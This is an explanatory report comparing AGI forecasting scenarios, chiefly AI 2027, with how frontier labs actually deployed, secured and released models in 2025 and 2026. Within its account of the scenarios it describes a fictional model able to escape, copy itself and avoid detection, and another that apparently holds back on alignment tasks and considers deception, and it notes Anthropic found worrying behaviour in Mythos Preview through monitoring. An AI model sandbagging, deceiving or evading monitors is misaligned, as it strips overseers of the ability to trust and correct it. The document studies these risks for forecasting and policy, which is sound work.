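# What AGI scenarios predicted frontier AI labs would do, and what the labs did in 2025 and 2026

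## How frontier labs build, use, release and guard their models

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day. Several writers have published scenarios of rapid AI progress that predict what these labs will do and when. The best known is AI 2027, which appeared in April 2025 and follows a fictional leading lab named OpenBrain. In these scenarios, the labs keep their strongest models for themselves, tighten security against spies, involve the government and overrule their own safety staff. Most of this would happen inside a company, so comparing the scenarios with real labs requires knowing how a model is built, who can use it at each stage, and what a lab has to protect.

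### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through all the usual stages except the last. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, using a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Next came post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant with the behavior and limits its maker wants. Along the way, engineers saved "snapshots", copies of the model at successive points. They also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers could see what the model can do when it does not refuse. At this stage, only the people who train and test a model can use it, and people outside the company may not know it exists.

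Before opening an early version of the model to wide use by staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic added this review, the first of its kind at the company, because the model had shown early signs of unusual ability. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A wider definition also counts a lab's own use of a model that outsiders already have. This definition suits the study of labs' conduct better, because a lab can sell a model and also run it in-house with far more freedom. The in-house copy may lack the refusals and filters that customers get. It may also have what no customer's copy has, such as large amounts of computing power,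 the company's code and permission to change that code. Stix and colleagues, who wrote for the safety organisation Apollo Research, present these differences only as plausible, because they found almost no public evidence of what labs did.

Internal deployment also works as a test, and it sometimes reveals problems that formal tests miss. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only by monitoring its staff's use of the model after the 24-hour review had ended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this detail as overlooked.

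Anthropic also gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, to look for dangers in hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Then, on 7 April, it announced a restricted release, in which selected organisations that maintain important software could use the model for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic published a document of more than 240 pages but did not give the public access to the model. The usual last stage is a general release, in which any user, paying or free, can use the model.

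Mythos Preview went into restricted release six weeks after internal use began. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Stix and colleagues put the gap between internal availability and release to outsiders at six months. The scenarios make claims about a slightly different quantity, the release lag, which runs from the moment a capability first exists inside a lab to its general release. Outsiders can rarely date that moment. A capability may already be present in a snapshot that only a few engineers have tried, so counting from internal deployment gives a minimum. Mythos Preview had still not been generally released on 7 April, so its full lag was not yet known.

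### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its maker's permission or monitoring. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, weights are a good target for theft because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the file.

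Ordinary customers send text to the lab's servers and get text back, without access to the model's weights. RAND counted five settings in which a lab still has to protect the weights: training, research, internal deployment, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own machines.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a technique for further training a model after its initial training. They matter because better methods reduce the hardware a lab needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods can also be described very briefly.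 Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Model weights and secrets can leak in different ways because they differ so much in size. Frontier weights run to terabytes. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, compared stealing two terabytes of weights in a month with stealing one kilobyte of secrets. Dean put the gap at around a million times, though the two figures imply about two billion. Taking two terabytes in a month means moving an average of roughly 770 kilobytes per second, which a lab can watch for or cap. One kilobyte is about 170 words of English. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees had broad access to a leading lab's secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. If so, a rival could get the secrets by hiring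 one of those employees.

Weights and secrets therefore need different defences. A lab can hold its weights on a few guarded servers, let staff work with the model through software that does not give them the weights file, and limit how much data leaves the building. These measures do not stop staff from revealing secrets in conversation. To protect secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, so that few people know more than their own part, though they accept that complete isolation may be impossible. Compartments hinder researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

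Someone who steals a model's weights has one working model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only once someone with enough chips, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every later model. A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's ability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

### RAND's five security levels

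RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale, SL1 to SL5, that both the scenarios and the labs have since used. A system at each level can probably keep out a certain class of attacker. The budgets and teams below are for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Team and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | One person, several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | One person, several weeks |
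| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own insiders | Up to $1 million | Ten people, several months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | 100 people, one year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | 1,000 people, several years |

The steps up to SL3 and SL5 are larger than they look. At SL3, the attacker may be a senior researcher with a grudge, who has little money but already has a pass to the building. RAND words its claim more weakly for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the attack. Each of the top states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type.

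RAND listed protective measures for the levels as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime. A lab that says it has reached SL3 is therefore giving its own judgement unless an outside assessor has checked. A lab's level may also depend on what is being protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep separate scales for weights and secrets, and note that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets.

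Dean also separated weights from secrets in 2025, and set numerical thresholds for each. In AI 2027, a lab has reached a given security level for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. For secrets, a theft counts as successful if the attacker gets more than one kilobyte of the ten most important from the past month. These thresholds are stricter and more exact than RAND's, so a lab could meet "SL3" under one definition and miss it under the other.

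The upper levels would change how a lab works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 5 measures for protecting secrets include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. They think some of the protections at levels 4 and 5 may need government help. Their experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

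### What labs publish, and who tests the models

A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A lab can also be more cautious than its framework requires. Anthropic says its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

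A system card describes a lab's tests of one model, and the lab normally publishes it when the model comes out. A risk report is periodic and covers the dangers from all of a lab's models together. Under the 2026 version of its policy, when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how that model changes the conclusions of the last risk report. The lab itself writes all three kinds of document.

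Governments have their own testers. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release (OrangeSlices AI, *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the parties had since renegotiated them.

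CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the confusion that resulted. By October the centre's new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

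### Why outsiders know so little

The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey, concluded in early 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Stix and colleagues looked for cases and found only a handful: OpenAI's own remarks about GPT-4 and a voice model, a research paper from Meta, and an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Labs have commercial reasons not to disclose such models, because competitors who learn what a hidden model can do also learn what is possible and how far behind they are.

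The US government's capacity to test frontier models is limited, and it has published little about its testing. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

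Most of the evidence therefore consists of what labs disclose, either by choice or because laws, courts or their own policies require it, and what employees leak. An admission that embarrasses the company, like Anthropic's about the behaviour its review had missed, is stronger evidence than a reassurance. Silence is very weak evidence. The claim that labs hide their best models is much easier to confirm than to refute, because a lab can prove that it had a hidden model by announcing it, but no public document could prove that it has none.

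### Four verdicts on a dated claim

The scenarios date their claims, many of them to 2027, and the record here stops on 6 December 2026. Suppose a hypothetical scenario has the leading lab banning personal phones from its offices in March 2027. That claim is not yet due if no lab has banned them by the time the record stops, and early if a leading lab did so in October 2026.

Now suppose the scenario had put the ban in March 2026. The claim is then due, meaning that its date has passed and it can be checked against events. A lab's announcement of the ban that spring would bear it out. If nobody outside the labs knows their rules on phones, the claim stays due and unsettled. Evidence against the ban, such as photographs from that summer of the lab's researchers holding phones at their desks, would contradict it.

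## What the scenarios said labs would do, 2021 to April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, but hoped the events they described would not happen. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending, which they wrote first because it seemed most plausible to them, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

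*AI 2027* uses 2027 as the year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the best humans at all cognitive work, because its authors considered that the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which each author gave even odds of AGI arriving, were later. Kokotajlo and Lifland put those medians between 2028 and 2035 in the footnotes. A forecaster's most likely year can come before the median when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. The authors first mentioned this difference in a footnote, then moved it to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

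AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecasts through the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, than in its later ones. After 2026, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and AI 2027 says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's conduct depends more on what its models can do than on the date. For example, it hides Agent-2 because the model can hack and speed up research. If a real lab built such a model only in 2029, AI 2027 would presumably predict the same conduct then. A wrong date would therefore count against the scenario's timing, but it wouldn't show whether the scenario was right about how labs behave.

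Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), covers 2022 to 2026 year by year. Its labs sell what they build. By 2023 their revenue repays the cost of training within a year or so, and by 2026 customers download a smarter version of their AI companion every month. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praised this forecast as almost entirely right. He also noted that it had predicted some events too late. It expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which happened in late 2022, and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. Alexander was praising a co-author. The successes the team cites also mostly concern technology and spending, such as training runs costing $100 million, so they are weak evidence of whether Kokotajlo could predict how labs would treat spies, officials or their own safety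 staff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a former OpenAI researcher, made related predictions in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Apollo Research did so in a primer on internal deployment, published in the same month as *AI 2027*.

### How OpenBrain hides its best models

Through 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain releases models to stay ahead of competitors. It finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it in-house. In early 2026, several rivals' public models catch up with the older Agent-0, including one with downloadable weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in 2026 it adds Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much.

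Even so, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, a gap opens in early 2026 between OpenBrain's internal and public capabilities. The models are best at AI research, so the public's understanding of the frontier falls further behind. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI able to automate AI research was dangerous, and OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to inform the public.

In January 2027 OpenBrain stops releasing its best model. Its safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company presents withholding the model as responsible, but mainly wants Agent-2 for its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give two ordinary reasons for the delay. Further training is still improving the model, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet. A few months also often pass between an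 internal result and a release, partly because of safety testing.

A real lab's motives would be harder to judge than those of OpenBrain, the fictional lab in AI 2027. If a real lab withheld a model and cited danger, outsiders couldn't tell from that explanation alone whether the company meant it. How the lab used the model in the meantime would be better evidence. While OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, it has thousands of copies working on AI research.

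Very few people know what Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 employees:

- 140 who make models more capable
- 25 in security, monitoring and control
- 15 who test for dangerous abilities
- 10 in alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its makers intend
- 10 executives

The 50 officials come from the White House (15), the defence and energy departments (10 each), the cybersecurity agency CISA (10) and the US AI Safety Institute (5), which the government later renamed CAISI. Chinese spies also know about the model, but British testers do not. OpenBrain has promised to show the testers its models before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the promise does not cover a model it keeps internal.

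The secrecy partly ends in July 2027. Trailing American companies, about six months behind, release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and they press for regulation to slow OpenBrain. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before the public does. OpenBrain has had Agent-3 since March and keeps it in-house.

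Withholding a model is different from keeping it secret. A lab that announced a powerful model and published its test results but refused to sell it would match the prediction about withholding but contradict the one about secrecy.

### Would secrecy pay?

Kokotajlo made the general argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement. This delay within one company is separate from OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which the scenario also puts at three to nine months. His guess covers only the time to announcement, so the delay before release is longer when a lab announces a model but holds it back.

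Kokotajlo expected leaders to try to keep AGI secret for longer than this, while using it to build still stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash and want to avoid making competitors race harder. Privately, they might also fear that opponents at home or abroad would shut them down. Secrecy would also become easier, because a lab with AGI could do its research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union.

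Kokotajlo considered such secrecy dangerous because it would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. He had once thought that openness would set off a race. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn what was being kept secret even if the American public did not. He wanted companies to publish their internal models' test scores, let at least 10,000 outside researchers study those models under monitoring, and leave staff free to criticise the company's safety arguments in public. If a leading lab did all this, it would be strong evidence against his prediction.

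Stix and colleagues reached a similar forecast from economics. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that could do the work of many more of them might be worth more inside the company than on the market. Selling a strong model also helps competitors catch up, which is a greater risk if the first company to reach AGI wins most of that market. Stix and colleagues thought it likely that companies would keep more and more systems internal, especially the most advanced, possibly for as long as they were in use. Safe Superintelligence had already said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then in-house.

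The first argument against secrecy is that a lab gives up sales by hiding its best model, and investors look at sales and user numbers when deciding whether to fund the next one. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so it still needs outside money. Customers may also leave if rivals sell something nearly as good as the hidden model. OpenBrain avoids these problems by selling older and smaller models while keeping the best one to itself, which works only if its lead is large enough for last year's model to remain attractive.

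*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that Google would be much more likely than OpenAI to use a vastly improved model internally, and much less likely to sell it directly to the public. Gyges, a critic of the scenario, read its company OpenBrain as a thinly disguised OpenAI. On this view, the scenario gives the secretive strategy to OpenAI when it would suit Google better.

Kokotajlo also gave a technical reason he could be wrong. If AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, a company could hardly train it in secret. He did not expect AGI to need those conversations.

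### Using AI to speed up AI research

In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research, because automating more of that research would help it outpace China and its American competitors. Coding suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether a program works, and the company's own code provides many relevant examples.

*AI 2027* uses an "AI R&D multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up a lab's algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, a lab using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code 30 times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of 30.

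The multiplier leaves out progress from using more computing power, which the scenario treats as about half of the total. If only the algorithmic half speeds up, a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. A multiplier of 1.5 then makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 3 doubles it.

OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 2, and Agent-2 gives 3. The multiplier then rises to 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier is still only 4 because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks.

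In January 2027 each OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. By June most of the humans can no longer contribute usefully, although research would still slow by half without them. The company increasingly takes Agent-3's advice on strategy, and by September it has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

Stix and colleagues thought that a model doing such work might even have permission to change the code that trains or monitors its successors. Each extra permission makes a model more useful but its work harder to oversee. Good practice in 2025 was for a human engineer to review whatever AI wrote, but a model may write code faster than people can review it.

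Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, because it compares a lab with a hypothetical version of itself without AI. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute, because if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, AI could write nearly all the code and still speed up progress only slightly.

### Guarding weights and secrets

OpenBrain begins 2026 at SL2, secure only against opportunistic hackers. About 5% of its staff work on security, but the company mostly stops them from introducing measures that would slow research. Its executives take theft more seriously once Agent-1 is speeding up their own work, because China could speed up its research by nearly 50% if it stole the weights. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

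Dean explained the timing in the security supplement. He judged that, as of December 2024, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights, because around 1,000 employees could work with the weights in their daily research. He thought Google might already be at SL3. He expected little improvement in 2025, because the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a model close to the frontier for anyone to download, which made protecting American models seem less urgent. He expected a lead in AI research to begin compounding in 2026, which would give labs a reason to limit fast connections out of their data centres.

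Dean expected algorithmic secrets to remain exposed for longer, with no significant change in office or staff security through 2026. By then, about 2,000 people at the leading lab would know important secrets. Dean assumed that 1% of them, or about 20 people, would be leaking to China that year, either as spies or under coercion. Dean started from an estimate of 0.5% for 2024, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

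In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2. China's leaders had considered stealing Agent-1 in 2026, but they waited because they thought they might get only one chance before OpenBrain noticed and tightened its security. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House.

Security then improves quickly. By May the weights are protected at roughly SL4. Dean thought that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months with a top-priority government effort. OpenBrain also cuts the number of people who know its latest secrets to 200, and then to about 100 by the end of 2027. It can do this because AI has taken over so much of the research.

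Aschenbrenner had been more alarmed in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American labs would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months (between June 2025 and June 2026). He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that the labs did almost nothing to check their backgrounds or limit what each person knew. Even Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

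Competition explained much of this neglect. A measure that slowed research by 10% could set one lab back against its rivals, even if the country would benefit from every lab adopting it. Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect their secrets. Some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

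Keeping out a determined state would require much more, including data centres with no outside connections, offices built for classified work, and intense staff vetting. Aschenbrenner argued that only the government had the powers and expertise for this.

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak is hard to confirm or rule out. A stolen idea may leave no trace, and a Chinese lab that uses the same method may have discovered it independently. He was also warning about what would happen if labs did not change, so better security could prevent the leak without showing that he was wrong about the danger.

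### Bringing in the government

In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins to give OpenBrain more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The company announces them without drawing attention to them. Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual purchasing rules, but they were not confident about that detail.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute in February 2027. It wants to stay on good terms with the White House, which is basically the only body that can stop it, because Congress and the courts are too slow, divided or poorly informed. A friendly administration could also help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. Kokotajlo gave another reason for seeking the president's support in his AI Futures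 Project essay. A president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supports it may see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. They discuss nationalising OpenBrain but decide only to add security requirements to its contract. After China steals the weights, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months.

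In August, with the multiplier at 25, the government wiretaps employees to find spies. It also draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Under the plan, the government could take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In October, after a leak to the press, the government expands the contract again to create an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down when employees protest.

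In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the state would go further, with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn grim around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked critical systems or officials discovered how deeply China had infiltrated the labs.

The project could stop short of nationalisation. Labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, or the labs might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought that a private company could not withstand China's full espionage effort, and that the government would never leave such a powerful military technology under a chief executive's sole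 control.

A defence contract or a government test of an unreleased model would fit the early steps in *AI 2027*, where the state works mainly with one favoured company. Neither would show that the government project Aschenbrenner predicted had begun, because labs can do both and remain independent competitors.

Aschenbrenner's critics questioned both the forecast and the value of such a project. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls the forecast "performative", meaning that describing a dangerous national race makes one more likely. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that to keep AGI from China, the United States would need to control some step that China could not easily reproduce. Software that organises a model's reasoning does not seem to be such a step, since a few engineers at one start-up built an effective version in a few months.

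### Overruling the safety staff

By April 2027, OpenBrain's leaders generally take the view that they have a team looking into safety concerns, that current methods seem to work well enough, and that anyone who disagrees has to prove it. During security clearances the following month, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers, as well as some foreigners and people with suspect political views. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work.

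The main dispute is about Agent-4, which OpenBrain has by September. Agent-3, which the company uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception. In response, the human safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3 until they understand what is happening. Leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese project is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and Congress issues subpoenas.

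In the *AI 2027* race ending, the oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and then ignores further memos from its alignment team. Government officials sit on the committee, so the company does not overrule its safety staff alone. *AI 2027* treats the vote for Agent-4 as more plausible than the alternative but not inevitable, and includes a second ending in which the decision goes the other way.

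Competition with China is the main argument against stopping. Also, only 10 of the 200 employees who know about Agent-2 work on alignment. Kokotajlo added in his essay that the people in charge would want to believe they had not been taking huge risks.

A resignation or dismissal would be weak evidence for this part of the scenario, because people leave companies for many reasons. A written warning about a particular model would be stronger evidence if the lab then went ahead without addressing it.

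### The claims and how to test them

The claims in the table come from *AI 2027* unless the first column names another source.

| Claim | Date | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | | | |
| A gap opens between the leading lab's internal and public capabilities | Early 2026 | The lab reveals that it used a much stronger model for months before announcing it | The lab promptly publishes its best internal results |
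| The lab withholds its best model, and only about 200 staff and 50 officials know what it can do | January 2027 | Documents or leaks show a hidden model and a short access list | The lab releases its best model, or announces it and describes its abilities |
| The lab releases a cheaper version of the successor when rivals catch up | July 2027 | A smaller model comes out soon after rivals close the gap, while the full model stays inside | The lab releases the full model, or nothing even after rivals catch up |
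| Leaders try to keep AGI secret for longer than the usual three to nine months (AI Futures Project) | When a lab has AGI | Later disclosures show a longer delay before the announcement | The lab announces AGI promptly and lets outsiders study it |
| **Internal deployment** | | | |
| The leading lab's AI R&D multiplier reaches 1.5 | Early 2026 | Good estimates of the lab's algorithmic progress come out near 1.5 | Good estimates show little or no speed-up |
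| The multiplier reaches 3 | January 2027 | The same kind of evidence points to about 3 | AI writes much more code, but algorithmic progress hardly speeds up |
| More of the most advanced systems stay inside, possibly for as long as they are in use (Stix and colleagues) | No date | Labs retire strong models without ever releasing them | Labs continue to release nearly all their strongest models |
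| **Security** | | | |
| The leading lab is at SL2, then reaches SL3 for weights | Early 2026, then mid-2026 | Outside assessors confirm the levels | Assessors find that the lab was already at SL3, or failed to reach it |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China (Situational Awareness) | June 2025 to June 2026 | A court case or investigation traces important methods to a leak | Strong evidence shows that the labs kept these methods secret |
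| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | The lab or government confirms the theft | The date passes, and a thorough investigation finds no theft |
| **Government** | | | |
| The Defense Department expands its direct contracts with the leading lab | Late 2026 | New or larger contracts cover cyber work, data analysis or research | The department cuts the lab's contracts or stops working with it |
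| Officials see the withheld model, and military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team | February 2027 | Officials confirm the briefings and postings | The lab keeps officials uninformed, or the government refuses to help |
| Everyone working on the lab's models must obtain a security clearance | May to July 2027 | A contract or order imposes the rule | Staff without clearances continue to work on the best models |
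| The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to take rivals' data centres | August 2027 | A planning document or official account describes such a plan | Records show that officials rejected the idea |
| Officials and company leaders form a joint oversight committee | October 2027 | Officials gain a formal vote on how the lab uses its models | The government only gives advice or tests models |
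| A government AGI project begins, and leading labs merge their efforts (Situational Awareness) | 2027 or 2028 | Labs combine staff or computing power under government direction | Labs remain separate competitors through 2028 |
| **Safety staff** | | | |
| The lab sidelines or fires safety sympathisers during security checks | May 2027 onwards | Records link removals to safety views or fear of whistleblowing | Safety staff receive clearances and keep their access |
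| A whistleblower gives the press an internal warning about a model | October 2027 | A newspaper publishes an authentic memo | The lab publishes the warning itself |
| Company leaders and officials overrule a request to stop using a dangerous model | October 2027, race ending | Minutes or testimony show the warning and the decision to continue | The lab stops using the model until it has dealt with the warning |

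## How quickly labs released their best models, April 2025 to March 2026

In *AI 2027*, a gap opens in early 2026 between what OpenBrain's internal models can do and what the public can use. If the scenario was right, that gap should have appeared by the end of March 2026. Over the preceding year, when outsiders can date a model, the real labs mostly released it within weeks or a few months of that date. The longest waits were for models that reason at length, and OpenAI announced those well before it released them.

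Releasing a model within a few months does not contradict AI 2027, because its fictional lab, OpenBrain, holds Agent-1 back for less than half a year. OpenBrain doesn't stop releasing its best model until January 2027, so that prediction can't be checked yet. Testing the scenario against early 2026 requires knowing whether the labs had internal models clearly better than their released ones, and how far ahead those models were.

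### The mathematics olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, according to Wei's post, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Sixty-seven of the 630 human contestants won gold.

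Wei added that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon, but that the olympiad model was a separate research model. The company did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. OpenAI therefore openly acknowledged a gap between its internal and public models half a year before one appears in the scenario.

The capability was probably new. A team of three had worked towards it for just two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. If no OpenAI model could reach gold level before they started, the company announced the capability within about two months of first having it, faster than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. The methods may have been older, since Wei credited general advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

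Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI, for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. The contest's organisers had certified Google's result, whereas OpenAI had not entered and had arranged its own grading. The organisers had also asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, according to Edwards (2025) in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, but OpenAI announced its result nine days before then. In this case, competition sped up the announcement of a result but not the release of the model.

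### Release lags in six cases

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, followed the same order. OpenAI announced it with test scores in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, about two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. The table also lists five later cases. The first date in each row is usually that of a public statement, and the model must have existed before then, so most of the lags are minimums.

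| Model | First known to exist inside the lab | General release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days, or almost four months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 19 July 2025, when Wei said it was coming soon | 7 August 2025 | At least 19 days |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | No clear date | Several months or more, going by OpenAI's plan |
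| Google's olympiad version of Deep Think | 21 July 2025 | December 2025, in a later version built on it | About four and a half months, if the later version is as good |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown, but perhaps after 24 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Less than 73 days, if so |
| OpenAI's model for the First Proof mathematics challenge | February 2026 | No clear date | Unknown |

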